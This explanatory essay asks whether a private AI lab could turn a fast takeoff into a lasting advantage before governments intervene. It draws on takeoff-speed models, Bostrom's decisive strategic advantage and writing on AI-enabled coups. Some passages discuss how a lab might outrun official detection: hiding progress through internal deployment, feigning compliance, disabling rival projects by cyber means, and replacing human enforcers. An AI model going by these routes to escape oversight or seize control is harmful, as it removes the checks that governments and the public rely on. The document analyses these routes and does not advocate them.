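# Could a Private AI Lab Secure Its Lead Before Governments Act?

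## What is a private AI exit, and why might it depend on speed?

A private AI exit happens when a private company ends the dangerous period of AI development without a government taking charge. The companies in question are the labs that develop the most capable AI models, most of them in the United States. Many people at these labs expect to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Superintelligence is arriving," Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote in late 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American labs, describes superintelligence as a possible "unmatched strategic advantage" for whoever builds and controls it. Some plans for AI safety count on a responsible lab getting that advantage first and using it to end the danger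 before anyone less careful catches up.

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, disagree about whether a lab would ever get the chance. Some feel sure that no government will step in before it is too late, while others feel just as sure that governments will. Officials and executives have begun a similar argument. "Both coasts think that they're in charge," Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Axios in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

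Few public figures explicitly defend a purely private exit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the risks call for both voluntary steps by companies and binding action by governments. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the state to take over the labs in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The White House has begun to influence which models labs release, although it has no specific legal authority to block a release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The private exit appears mostly as an assumption in other plans, when someone supposes that the right lab winning the race would solve the problem.

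### What the terms mean

A lab would make a private exit if its AI found a way to disable every reckless AI project on Earth, and the lab used that method and then kept watch by itself. If the lab instead gave the AI to the Department of Defense and officials disabled the projects, the danger might end just as well, but the exit would be public.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If a system did the work of one competent researcher in January and outperformed all the world's research institutes together by December, the takeoff would have lasted eleven months. (The months are invented.)

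A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including governments. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped much of this debate. Clear historical examples are hard to find. In an online discussion of the book's fifth chapter, led by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Other readers replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. The same reader proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion of 1941–42, so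 losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group inside the bomb project could easily have done so. This point is the most relevant to a lab, which is also a small group inside a country. The lead needed also depends on the era. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

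A *secure outcome* is a position that rivals and governments can no longer undo and in which the AI itself is under control. The American nuclear monopoly was at most an advantage. In the four years before the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949, the United States neither used the monopoly to stop rival programmes by force nor managed to trade it for international control of the technology. A lab with a huge lead could waste it in the same way. A lab that beat every competitor but then lost control of its own system would not have a secure outcome either.

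### From a lead to a secure outcome

The argument for a private exit runs roughly as follows.

1. One lab has better AI than anyone else, perhaps by only a few months.
2. The lab sets its AI to work on AI research. Its progress speeds up while its rivals still depend mainly on human researchers, so the gap widens.
3. The gap grows until the lab can outdo everyone, states included, at the things that yield power, such as breaking into computer systems or designing new technology.
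4. The lab uses this advantage to stop others from building dangerous AI, and makes its own position permanent before anyone can take the system away.

Bostrom gives the reasoning behind the widening gap in a simple expression:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the same effort produces less progress when recalcitrance is high. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and from then on every gain in ability also increases optimization power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom calls the expression, which divides optimization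 power by recalcitrance, merely qualitative because its terms have no agreed units.

He then shows how a modest lead could become an enormous one. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year. Going from human level to the crossover takes nine months, and reaching strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity, takes three more. One project starts six months ahead of the next.

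| Milestone | Leading project | Following project |
|---|---|---|
| Human level | month 0 | month 6 |
| Crossover | month 9 | month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | month 12 | month 18 |

The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader still gains what Bostrom regards as a decisive strategic advantage. A six-month lead is plausible. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, and the gaps he found between the first and second country included about one month for human spaceflight, about four years for the fission bomb and five years for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

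Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a lead would turn into dominance. In a guest note for KatjaGrace's discussion, he argued that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and that small groups with a head start usually fall behind larger ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. At the old rate, its work would then be worth about ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. A reader objected that the team might not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal efficiently. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely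 to have its assets taken by force than to take other people's.

The required multiple shrinks as the budget grows. By Christiano's arithmetic, a lab with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold gain, which is much less outlandish than 10,000. His point about force does not weaken in the same way, because a richer lab is also a more obvious target for seizure. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

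### What Bostrom expected of governments

Bostrom distinguishes takeoffs by how long they last. In a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, several projects would probably advance side by side, none with an overwhelming lead, and political institutions would have time to learn by trial and error. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (or weeks, when he discusses competitors). The first project would almost certainly complete its takeoff before the second began its own, and outsiders might notice nothing until it was over. Once it started, only existing preparations would help them, though anyone who saw it coming could act beforehand.

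Bostrom thinks that in a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, governments would not have time to build new political systems or surveillance regimes but could use existing ones. If intelligence agencies already regarded superintelligence as a national security priority, they would probably be watching the most promising private projects, and the host state could nationalise a project or shut it down. A shorter takeoff therefore helps a leading lab because competitors have less time to catch up and officials have less time to act.

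In his passage on monitoring, Bostrom writes that governments would likely try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed to be close to takeoff. A powerful state might also steal a foreign project, or destroy one it could not steal. All of this depends on the authorities seeing the takeoff coming, and in 2014 Bostrom did not think that intelligence agencies were looking very hard. He expected them to start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be just around the corner. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized".

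In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Mark Carrigan (2023) quoted the passage as an example of political naivety, especially because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms stood outside the national security apparatus. The criticism is fair, but it is unclear whether close ties between states and labs would make a private exit harder or easier. A state that already works closely with a lab may hear about a breakthrough sooner, but it may also depend on the lab too heavily to want to confront it.

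Carrigan's charge also omits the reasons Bostrom gives for thinking the state might fail. A secret project could be disguised as ordinary software work. Even experts find some breakthroughs hard to forecast. Bureaucracies can be rigid, industry groups lobby, and respectable officials avoid subjects associated with hype or charlatanry. Bostrom does not rule out a total intelligence failure, and even good intelligence might not be enough, because political leaders can ignore it. His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. To get it started, the physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project reached full scale.

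Two of his assumptions are now dated. He wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer and would therefore be hard to monitor. The leading labs now train their models in very large data centres, which by his reasoning makes them much easier to find. The alarm among prestigious scientists that he thought would draw official attention has also at least partly arrived. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act before it is too late. Neither change guarantees that officials will understand what a lab is doing, even if they know where it is.

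### Why a government might refuse

A more direct objection to the private exit, which applies however well intelligence agencies do their work, is that a responsible lab could win the race and still fail to prevent a disaster. Many people who think about AI for a living picture the future as a contest between labs in which governments play little part, and they join the lab they consider most responsible to help it win. But a careless competitor could release a dangerous system a month after that lab wins, and the winner's caution would have achieved nothing. The winner therefore has to stop everyone else, everywhere, from building AI irresponsibly, a step that writers on AI safety call a *pivotal act*.

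A company has no authority to ban AI projects worldwide. It cannot order a foreign ministry of defence to close a laboratory, or forbid its own government to start one. To enforce a ban against unwilling states, it would have to overpower them, in effect taking control of every government on Earth. Governments would have little reason to allow this. The company's good intentions would do little to reassure them, because they would see a tool that can halt any AI project in any country as a weapon that could be used against them.

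The objection that governments will not allow a private exit is persuasive about their motives. States guard their monopoly on force, and a lab that announced such a plan would invite a military response. A lab might avoid the confrontation by persuading governments to impose the ban themselves, but then governments would be in charge and the exit would no longer be private. The objection is weaker about governments' capacity to act, because it holds only if they find out while they can still stop the lab. A defender of the private exit can accept that states would want to intervene and reply that the lab will have finished before they do.

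A lab would arguably need quite a fast takeoff to escape a government that is fully motivated to take control and has jurisdiction where the lab's leaders and staff are. The lab could fight in court or feign compliance while hiding its progress, but it would have to keep this up until its position was secure, and the government could arrest its leaders and staff in the meantime.

A government could also gain control well before any dramatic seizure. Officials might pay each leading lab a friendly visit, say that nothing is official yet, and ask to follow its progress. They could tighten the arrangement as the technology got closer. This is one form of soft nationalisation, in which state control grows through rules, contracts and access rights without a change of owner. The government would then already have people inside the lab when a takeoff began.

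This depends almost entirely on the word "motivated". National security staff may recognize that a technology shifts the balance of power while elected politicians still treat it as an ordinary industry. Transformer reports that researchers spent years proposing ways for governments to respond to models with national security implications, but that state and federal legislators still failed to act quickly enough. Jurisdiction is also a limit, because Washington can reach a lab in San Francisco far more easily than a copy of the lab's methods abroad.

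### The steps on each side

The two camps, then, disagree less about who is stronger at the outset than about who gets through a sequence of steps first.

| Side | Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Progress | The lab's AI advances from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. |
| Lab | Conversion | The lab turns its superior AI into a secure outcome. |
| State | Detection | Officials learn of the decisive development and understand what it means. |
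| State | Decision | Someone with authority chooses to intervene. |
| State | Order | Officials find a legal basis and issue a command. |
| State | Compliance | The lab obeys, or the state makes it obey. |

*Conversion time* is how long a lab needs to turn superior AI into a secure outcome. The *detection lag* is the time between a decisive development inside the lab and the government's understanding of it. *Reaction time* runs from that understanding to an order that takes effect, so it covers the decision, the order and compliance. In its simplest form, a private exit against an unwilling government requires

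$$\text{progress} + \text{conversion} < \text{detection} + \text{decision} + \text{order} + \text{compliance}$$

where each word stands for the time that the step takes, and both sides count from the same day, say the day on which the lab's AI can first do the work of its own researchers.

The steps can start before that day, though. A government that already has inspectors in the lab has done most of its detection in advance, and one that has already drafted an order has settled some of the arguments. The lab can make detection slower through internal deployment, which means using a model in its own work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all, so that outsiders have no product to examine. *Radical Optionality*, a work on governing AI under uncertainty, points out that AI systems may have capabilities that even their developers are unaware of at first, in which case the lab cannot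 tell officials about them.

Compliance is the step most likely to change as a takeoff proceeds. Early on, a lab that receives a government order would probably respond through its lawyers, as other companies do. Late in conversion, it may be able to refuse, so an order that would have settled the matter one month could have little effect the next.

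## How fast could AI improve once it does its own research?

Bostrom's expression for the speed of a takeoff is too abstract to give an estimate in months, but later researchers have built models from quantities they can at least try to measure. Much of this work concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software, the better software does more research, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Software here means everything other than computer hardware: a model's design, its training methods, its data and the tools around it.

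Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh two forces similar to Bostrom's two terms: better AI does more research, but each improvement gets harder once researchers have made the easy discoveries. They think the first is probably stronger, because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They estimate that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months.

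### The number that decides whether progress accelerates

One number, *r*, measures the balance between the two forces. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. Software quality has doubled when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or has gained something equally useful, such as a smarter model.

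The simplest version of the loop needs only two equations. Let S be software quality and R cumulative research input. By the definition of *r*,

$$S = R^{\,r}$$

Once AI does all the research, the amount of research per month is proportional to the quality of the software. With suitable units,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = S$$

Differentiating the first equation, then substituting the second and R = S^(1/r), gives

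$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r R^{\,r-1}\frac{dR}{dt} = r\,S^{\,1-1/r}\cdot S$$

The growth rate of software, which is dS/dt divided by S, is therefore

$$r\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

Each doubling of *S* multiplies this rate by 2^(1−1/*r*). If *r* is 1, the rate never changes and software grows exponentially. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling makes progress about 12% faster. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling makes progress about 16% slower, so growth keeps slowing and the explosion ends.

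The twelve percent speedup compounds with each doubling. If the first doubling took a month, the next would take about 27 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine months. Real software cannot become infinitely good, but the simple case sets no upper limit on its quality. It also ignores the computing power that researchers need for experiments, allows no time for training each new model, and assumes that a million researchers working at once are exactly a thousand times as productive as a thousand.

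### Davidson and Houlden's model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds back most of these factors. Its scenario begins when a lab can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the lab 900 times as much research labour. In the scenario, the lab's stock of chips stays fixed, and the lab never pauses to let people check safety, assess legal risk or understand what its systems have done.

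Their equation for the growth of software is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \left(L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

L is cognitive labour, which grows in proportion to S, and C is the fixed amount of computing power for experiments. The exponent α gives the weight of labour relative to experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 because people who work at the same time get in one another's way and duplicate work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a lab suddenly doubles its parallel labour, and *r* as λα/β. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by

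$$2^{\,p(1-1/r)}$$

The simple case uses the same formula with *p* equal to 1. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of *p* is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 23%. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software adds about 3.5% to the pace, compared with 12% in the simple case. If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace doubled.

In the model, *r* falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limit, so even an explosion that starts with *r* above 1 eventually slows down. The model's four inputs are all very uncertain.

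| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden drew on a survey that asked five AI researchers how much faster AI progress would become with this much extra labour. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which implies that software progress alone would be about 10 times as fast. The same researchers' separate estimates of each source of the speed-up implied 28 times, and a simple economic calculation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

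The estimate of *r* begins with data on image recognition. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training became 1.4 doublings more efficient. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because efficient training also produces smarter models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements that labs make after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3, because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing.
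- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on ever larger machines.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over the research.

The estimate of *r* is close to 1, and several of the adjustments are large enough to move it to the other side of 1. Without the first adjustment, for example, *r* would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. That adjustment relies on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this uncertainty, although a sceptic could reasonably say that a range this wide means nobody knows what *r* is.

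The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training a fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning. They allow two to six orders of magnitude to close that gap, then another four to ten for learning more efficiently than a human. For instance, an AI can study far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime, and its designers can use learning rules that a biological brain cannot. One order of magnitude corresponds to roughly a year of recent AI progress, so the model allows for roughly 6 to 16 more years' worth of progress at the recent rate.

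### What the model predicts

Davidson and Houlden sampled values from these ranges many times and recorded how much progress each run produced. They measure progress in years at the recent rate and assume that hardware and software each contributed half of recent progress. With hardware fixed, three years of total progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
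|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress separate GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT, and another three separate ChatGPT's original model from o3, a 2025 reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden expect the same amount of progress, starting from AI that matches top human experts in AI research, to produce systems well beyond humans in many broad fields.

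The one-year results depend little on acceleration. Suppose software progress jumped to some multiple of its old pace and then stayed there. Three years of total progress within one year would require a sixfold jump. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the jump's size between 2 and 32 times as equally likely, so the chance of at least a sixfold jump is about 60%, the same as their published result. Ten years of progress would require a 20-fold jump, which has a 17% chance, also very close to their result. Someone who doubts that the feedback loop accelerates could therefore still expect a fast takeoff, as long as they accept that 900 times the labour would make research several times faster.

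Acceleration matters more over four months. At a constant pace, making three years of progress in four months would require an 18-fold jump, which has about a 21% chance on the same assumptions. The model, which includes acceleration, gives about a 40% chance. The fastest scenarios therefore depend on *r* being well above 1, the part of the model with the weakest evidence.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn against trusting its exact numbers. Some of its assumptions probably make the explosion look too slow. For example, it holds the supply of chips fixed, though labs will presumably keep buying more. Other assumptions may make the explosion look too fast. The model assumes that extra computing power will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, but labs may have to use much of that power to generate good training data. The model also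 leaves out the possibility that a new kind of AI overturns the trend, or that progress with the current approach stalls soon after full automation.

A variant in which AI takes over research gradually gives similar odds of three years of progress within one year, but raises the chance of ten years of progress in that time from about 20% to about 30%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the values they used for *r* and the limits, which are more favourable because the variant starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain.

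### AI 2027's faster takeoff

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Davidson and Houlden place the forecast towards the aggressive end of their range, and their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median case in *AI 2027*.

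Kokotajlo and Lifland rely less on *r* than the other forecast does, and more on how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without help from AI. They then have to estimate how much AI would shorten that work. Their analysis implies that software progress would be 5 times as fast with a superhuman programmer, and 417 times as fast with an AI that surpasses the best human researchers. At the second rate, a lab would make a year's software progress in about 21 hours. It would have to fit everything it does in a year, including experiments and training runs, into that time.

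### Are chips the bottleneck?

A lab with millions of automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Experiments already use most of the computing power that labs devote to research. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs of models it released, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If experiments limit progress, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

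Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson and Houlden add that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips. The number of such experiments a lab can run has therefore not increased much, yet software has kept improving. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* also guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them down by only 40%.

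These replies depend on how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, more labour always helps, though by less and less. But if labour and experiments are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, extra labour eventually adds nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by studying how labs responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

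Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a further problem, which Cunningham and colleagues also take up. Algorithms for the initial stage of training improved about 2.5 times a year on the largest machines but only 1.5 times a year on small ones. Some of what looks like progress in software may thus depend on progress in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

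Here C is the capability of a model, A the efficiency of its algorithms and T the computing power used to train it. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more chips. A software intelligence explosion would stop at that point, however many researchers took part. The real limit is surely less strict, and Davidson and Houlden already lower *r* from 3 to 1.7 to allow for fixed hardware. Whether that reduction is large enough is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

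The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a lab would not be limited to a fixed amount of hardware. But if chips are the bottleneck, progress can go only as fast as factories and power stations allow, and a lab's lead would grow much more slowly than you would expect from its number of automated researchers.

### How often can a lab train a new model?

Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion could last only months, even though training a leading model can take that long, because a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software efficiency would normally double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it would now have to double six times, with the extra doubling used to halve the length of a training run. Davidson and Houlden reran their model with this change and got almost identical odds. The change makes progress accelerate more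 slowly, but also slow down less sharply once *r* has fallen below 1.

AI's capabilities could grow without limit in a finite time only if a lab could keep shortening the research cycle. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of AI improving AI the *generation time*. He shows that this time must shrink towards zero for growth to become infinite in a finite period, however large the gain from each cycle. His example is an old model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI makes computers faster, which in turn speeds up its research. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and by the end of the fourth year there have been infinitely many doublings. If every doubling took at least a month, growth could still be very fast, but it would never become infinite in a finite time.

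Ord doubts that each round of AI improvement can get arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but a better method for the main training run takes months and a new generation of chip-making machinery takes decades. The quickest rounds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. He therefore pictures a takeoff that starts at the pace of human researchers, accelerates as AI takes over the work, continues at a steady but much higher rate, and finally levels off.

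This makes it much harder to believe in a sustained 417-fold speed-up, or in a takeoff of days or weeks, which Bostrom found plausible. It does not rule out a takeoff of several months. Ord points out that even a tenfold increase in speed, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Has the loop started?

A September 2026 version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the most careful estimate so far of how strong the feedback is. They conclude that AI progress is not yet *self-sustaining*, meaning able to keep accelerating even if a lab added no more people or chips.

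The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. By one estimate, efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of research effort. For AI-driven improvement to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

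The best available comparison gives a productivity gain of 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At the time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

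This conclusion depends on two uncertain figures, though. The first is how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that they become three times as efficient each year, but that figure covers only the initial stage of training. They also list an estimate of ten times a year for the whole training process. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already looks self-sustaining. The second is the engineers' fourfold gain, which they consider very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over the same 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below the 7% threshold.

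Two of the economists wrote in a METR (2026) note that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper itself, the feedback appears to be getting stronger, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength.

Several figures from the labs point the same way:

- By August 2026 AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.
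- At OpenAI, the share of research computing that goes to coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, Cunningham and colleagues report.
- The median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI work in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

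All three figures measure how much the labs use AI, which can rise long before discoveries come any faster. Measures of output are not much better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Comparisons of research decisions are more informative. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. That is a real gain in judgement, but the model is still far from being able to replace the researchers.

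In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warned in a GovAI paper that automation could compress years of progress into months or less. They argue that only a few thousand people do frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They also acknowledge that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. The warning deserves attention because of who signed it, but it does not provide the missing measurement of how much extra labour would speed up research.

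AI progress may also speed up only briefly, in a *growth spurt*. Suppose training has two parts that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at messier work. A lab could then have a software explosion without the broad abilities needed to secure its lead.

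It may be hard to tell these cases apart while they are happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can start amplifying itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without amplification. Ord likewise argues that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The evidence from 2026 is therefore a better guide to where the labs were that year than to how fast they would progress after full automation.

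### Three timescales

To compare AI progress with the pace of governments, we can fix an amount of progress and vary how long it takes. The amount used here is three years of progress at the recent rate, starting when AI can do all of a lab's research. Davidson and Houlden expect that to be enough for AI well beyond human ability in many fields, which fits the definition of a takeoff.

| Timescale | Length of takeoff | What would have to be true |
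|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 months | Software progress averages about 18 times its old pace. |
| Middle | 12 months | Software progress averages about 6 times its old pace. |
| Slow | 36 months | Bottlenecks cancel the extra labour, and AI keeps improving at its recent overall rate. |

The required speeds in the fast and middle cases assume no new chips, so a lab that kept adding hardware could succeed at somewhat lower speeds. Taken at face value, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 40% chance of a takeoff lasting four months or less, a 20% chance of one lasting between four months and a year, and a 40% chance of one lasting more than a year. These odds apply only if the lab fully automates its research and never stops to check the results.

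The middle case looks like the best single guess. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, the middle estimate, and progress does not accelerate after that, three years of progress would take nine months. Pauses for safety checks, failed training runs and shortages of computing power could easily add three more. The fast case remains quite possible, but it requires more of the uncertain inputs to turn out favourably, with *r* comfortably above 1 or the initial speed-up near the top of its range.

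The slow case becomes likely if experiments need many more chips or if AI remains poor at some essential part of research. It could last longer than 36 months, because the recent rate of progress depends on rapid growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

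## How long would a lab need to make its lead secure?

At the end of a takeoff, a lab would have much better AI than anyone else, but it would still have to make its lead secure. It would start with the same data centres, bank accounts and employees as before, in the same country, under a government that could still send the police.

People who expect a lab to secure its lead quickly usually point to the gap in capability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites him, describes a possible point after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that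 a temporary lead in speed becomes a permanent strategic position. How long a lab would need to secure its lead depends mostly on how much of the work it can do on computers.

### Four ways to use a lead

| Route | Steps that AI could shorten to days | Steps that would probably stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Economic dominance | Designing products, writing software, planning investments | Building data centres, chip factories, robots and power stations |
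| Political influence | Strategy, legal analysis, drafting messages | Elections, votes, appointments, winning allies |
| Cyber and military superiority | Finding weaknesses in software, designing weapons | Manufacturing weapons and putting them into service |
| Agreement | Drafting terms and ways to verify them | Negotiation, ratification, inspection |

A lab could earn a great deal from software alone, but turning the money into physical power takes longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the delays at each stage of AI development. Training a leading model takes about three months. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but producing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. New chip factories take years to build. AI might shorten all of these delays. Davidson and colleagues point out that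 fruit flies, including their brains, can double their numbers in about a day, though nobody has built a factory that can reproduce nearly that fast.

A lab could keep the gains from better software to itself, so a large software explosion could concentrate power in one company. The slow stages, improving chips and making more of them, depend on other owners too. Better chips require the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and more chips also require mines, builders and electricity. A lab that tried to escape its own government by building up industry would therefore need a lot of help from people under other governments.

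A lab could gain political influence with hardly any factories, but it would need people to agree. Even if AI planned a campaign in an afternoon, the lab would have to wait for congressional elections, which happen only every two years. It could try to win over current officials, but their successors could reverse whatever they granted, so the lab would have to keep winning over new officials.

The military route is the most disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may improve in small steps, none of which gives its owner dominance over a rival one step behind. It also considers the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. If so, a leader would need an advantage large and sudden enough to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrents, which might be hard to get. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide that advantage.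 The disagreement is largely about whether superior AI would produce new kinds of weapon or only better versions of existing ones. Even with a new kind of weapon, a lab would need somewhere to make it, since it starts with no weapons.

Cyber operations are the exception, because a lab with far superior AI might disable rival AI projects without manufacturing anything. That would give the lab more time, but its own government could still send police to its offices, so the lab would need some way to resist or satisfy the state.

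In the fourth route, governments accept the lab's position, perhaps in exchange for a share of the benefits and the right to inspect. This could be the most stable outcome, since governments would help maintain it. But they would have to leave the lab in charge, and they are unlikely to agree to that quickly, if at all.

### Could a very small group seize power?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that conversion might not need many people. It was written as a warning, and much of it deals with prevention. It starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups rarely happen in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.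 AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove this protection.

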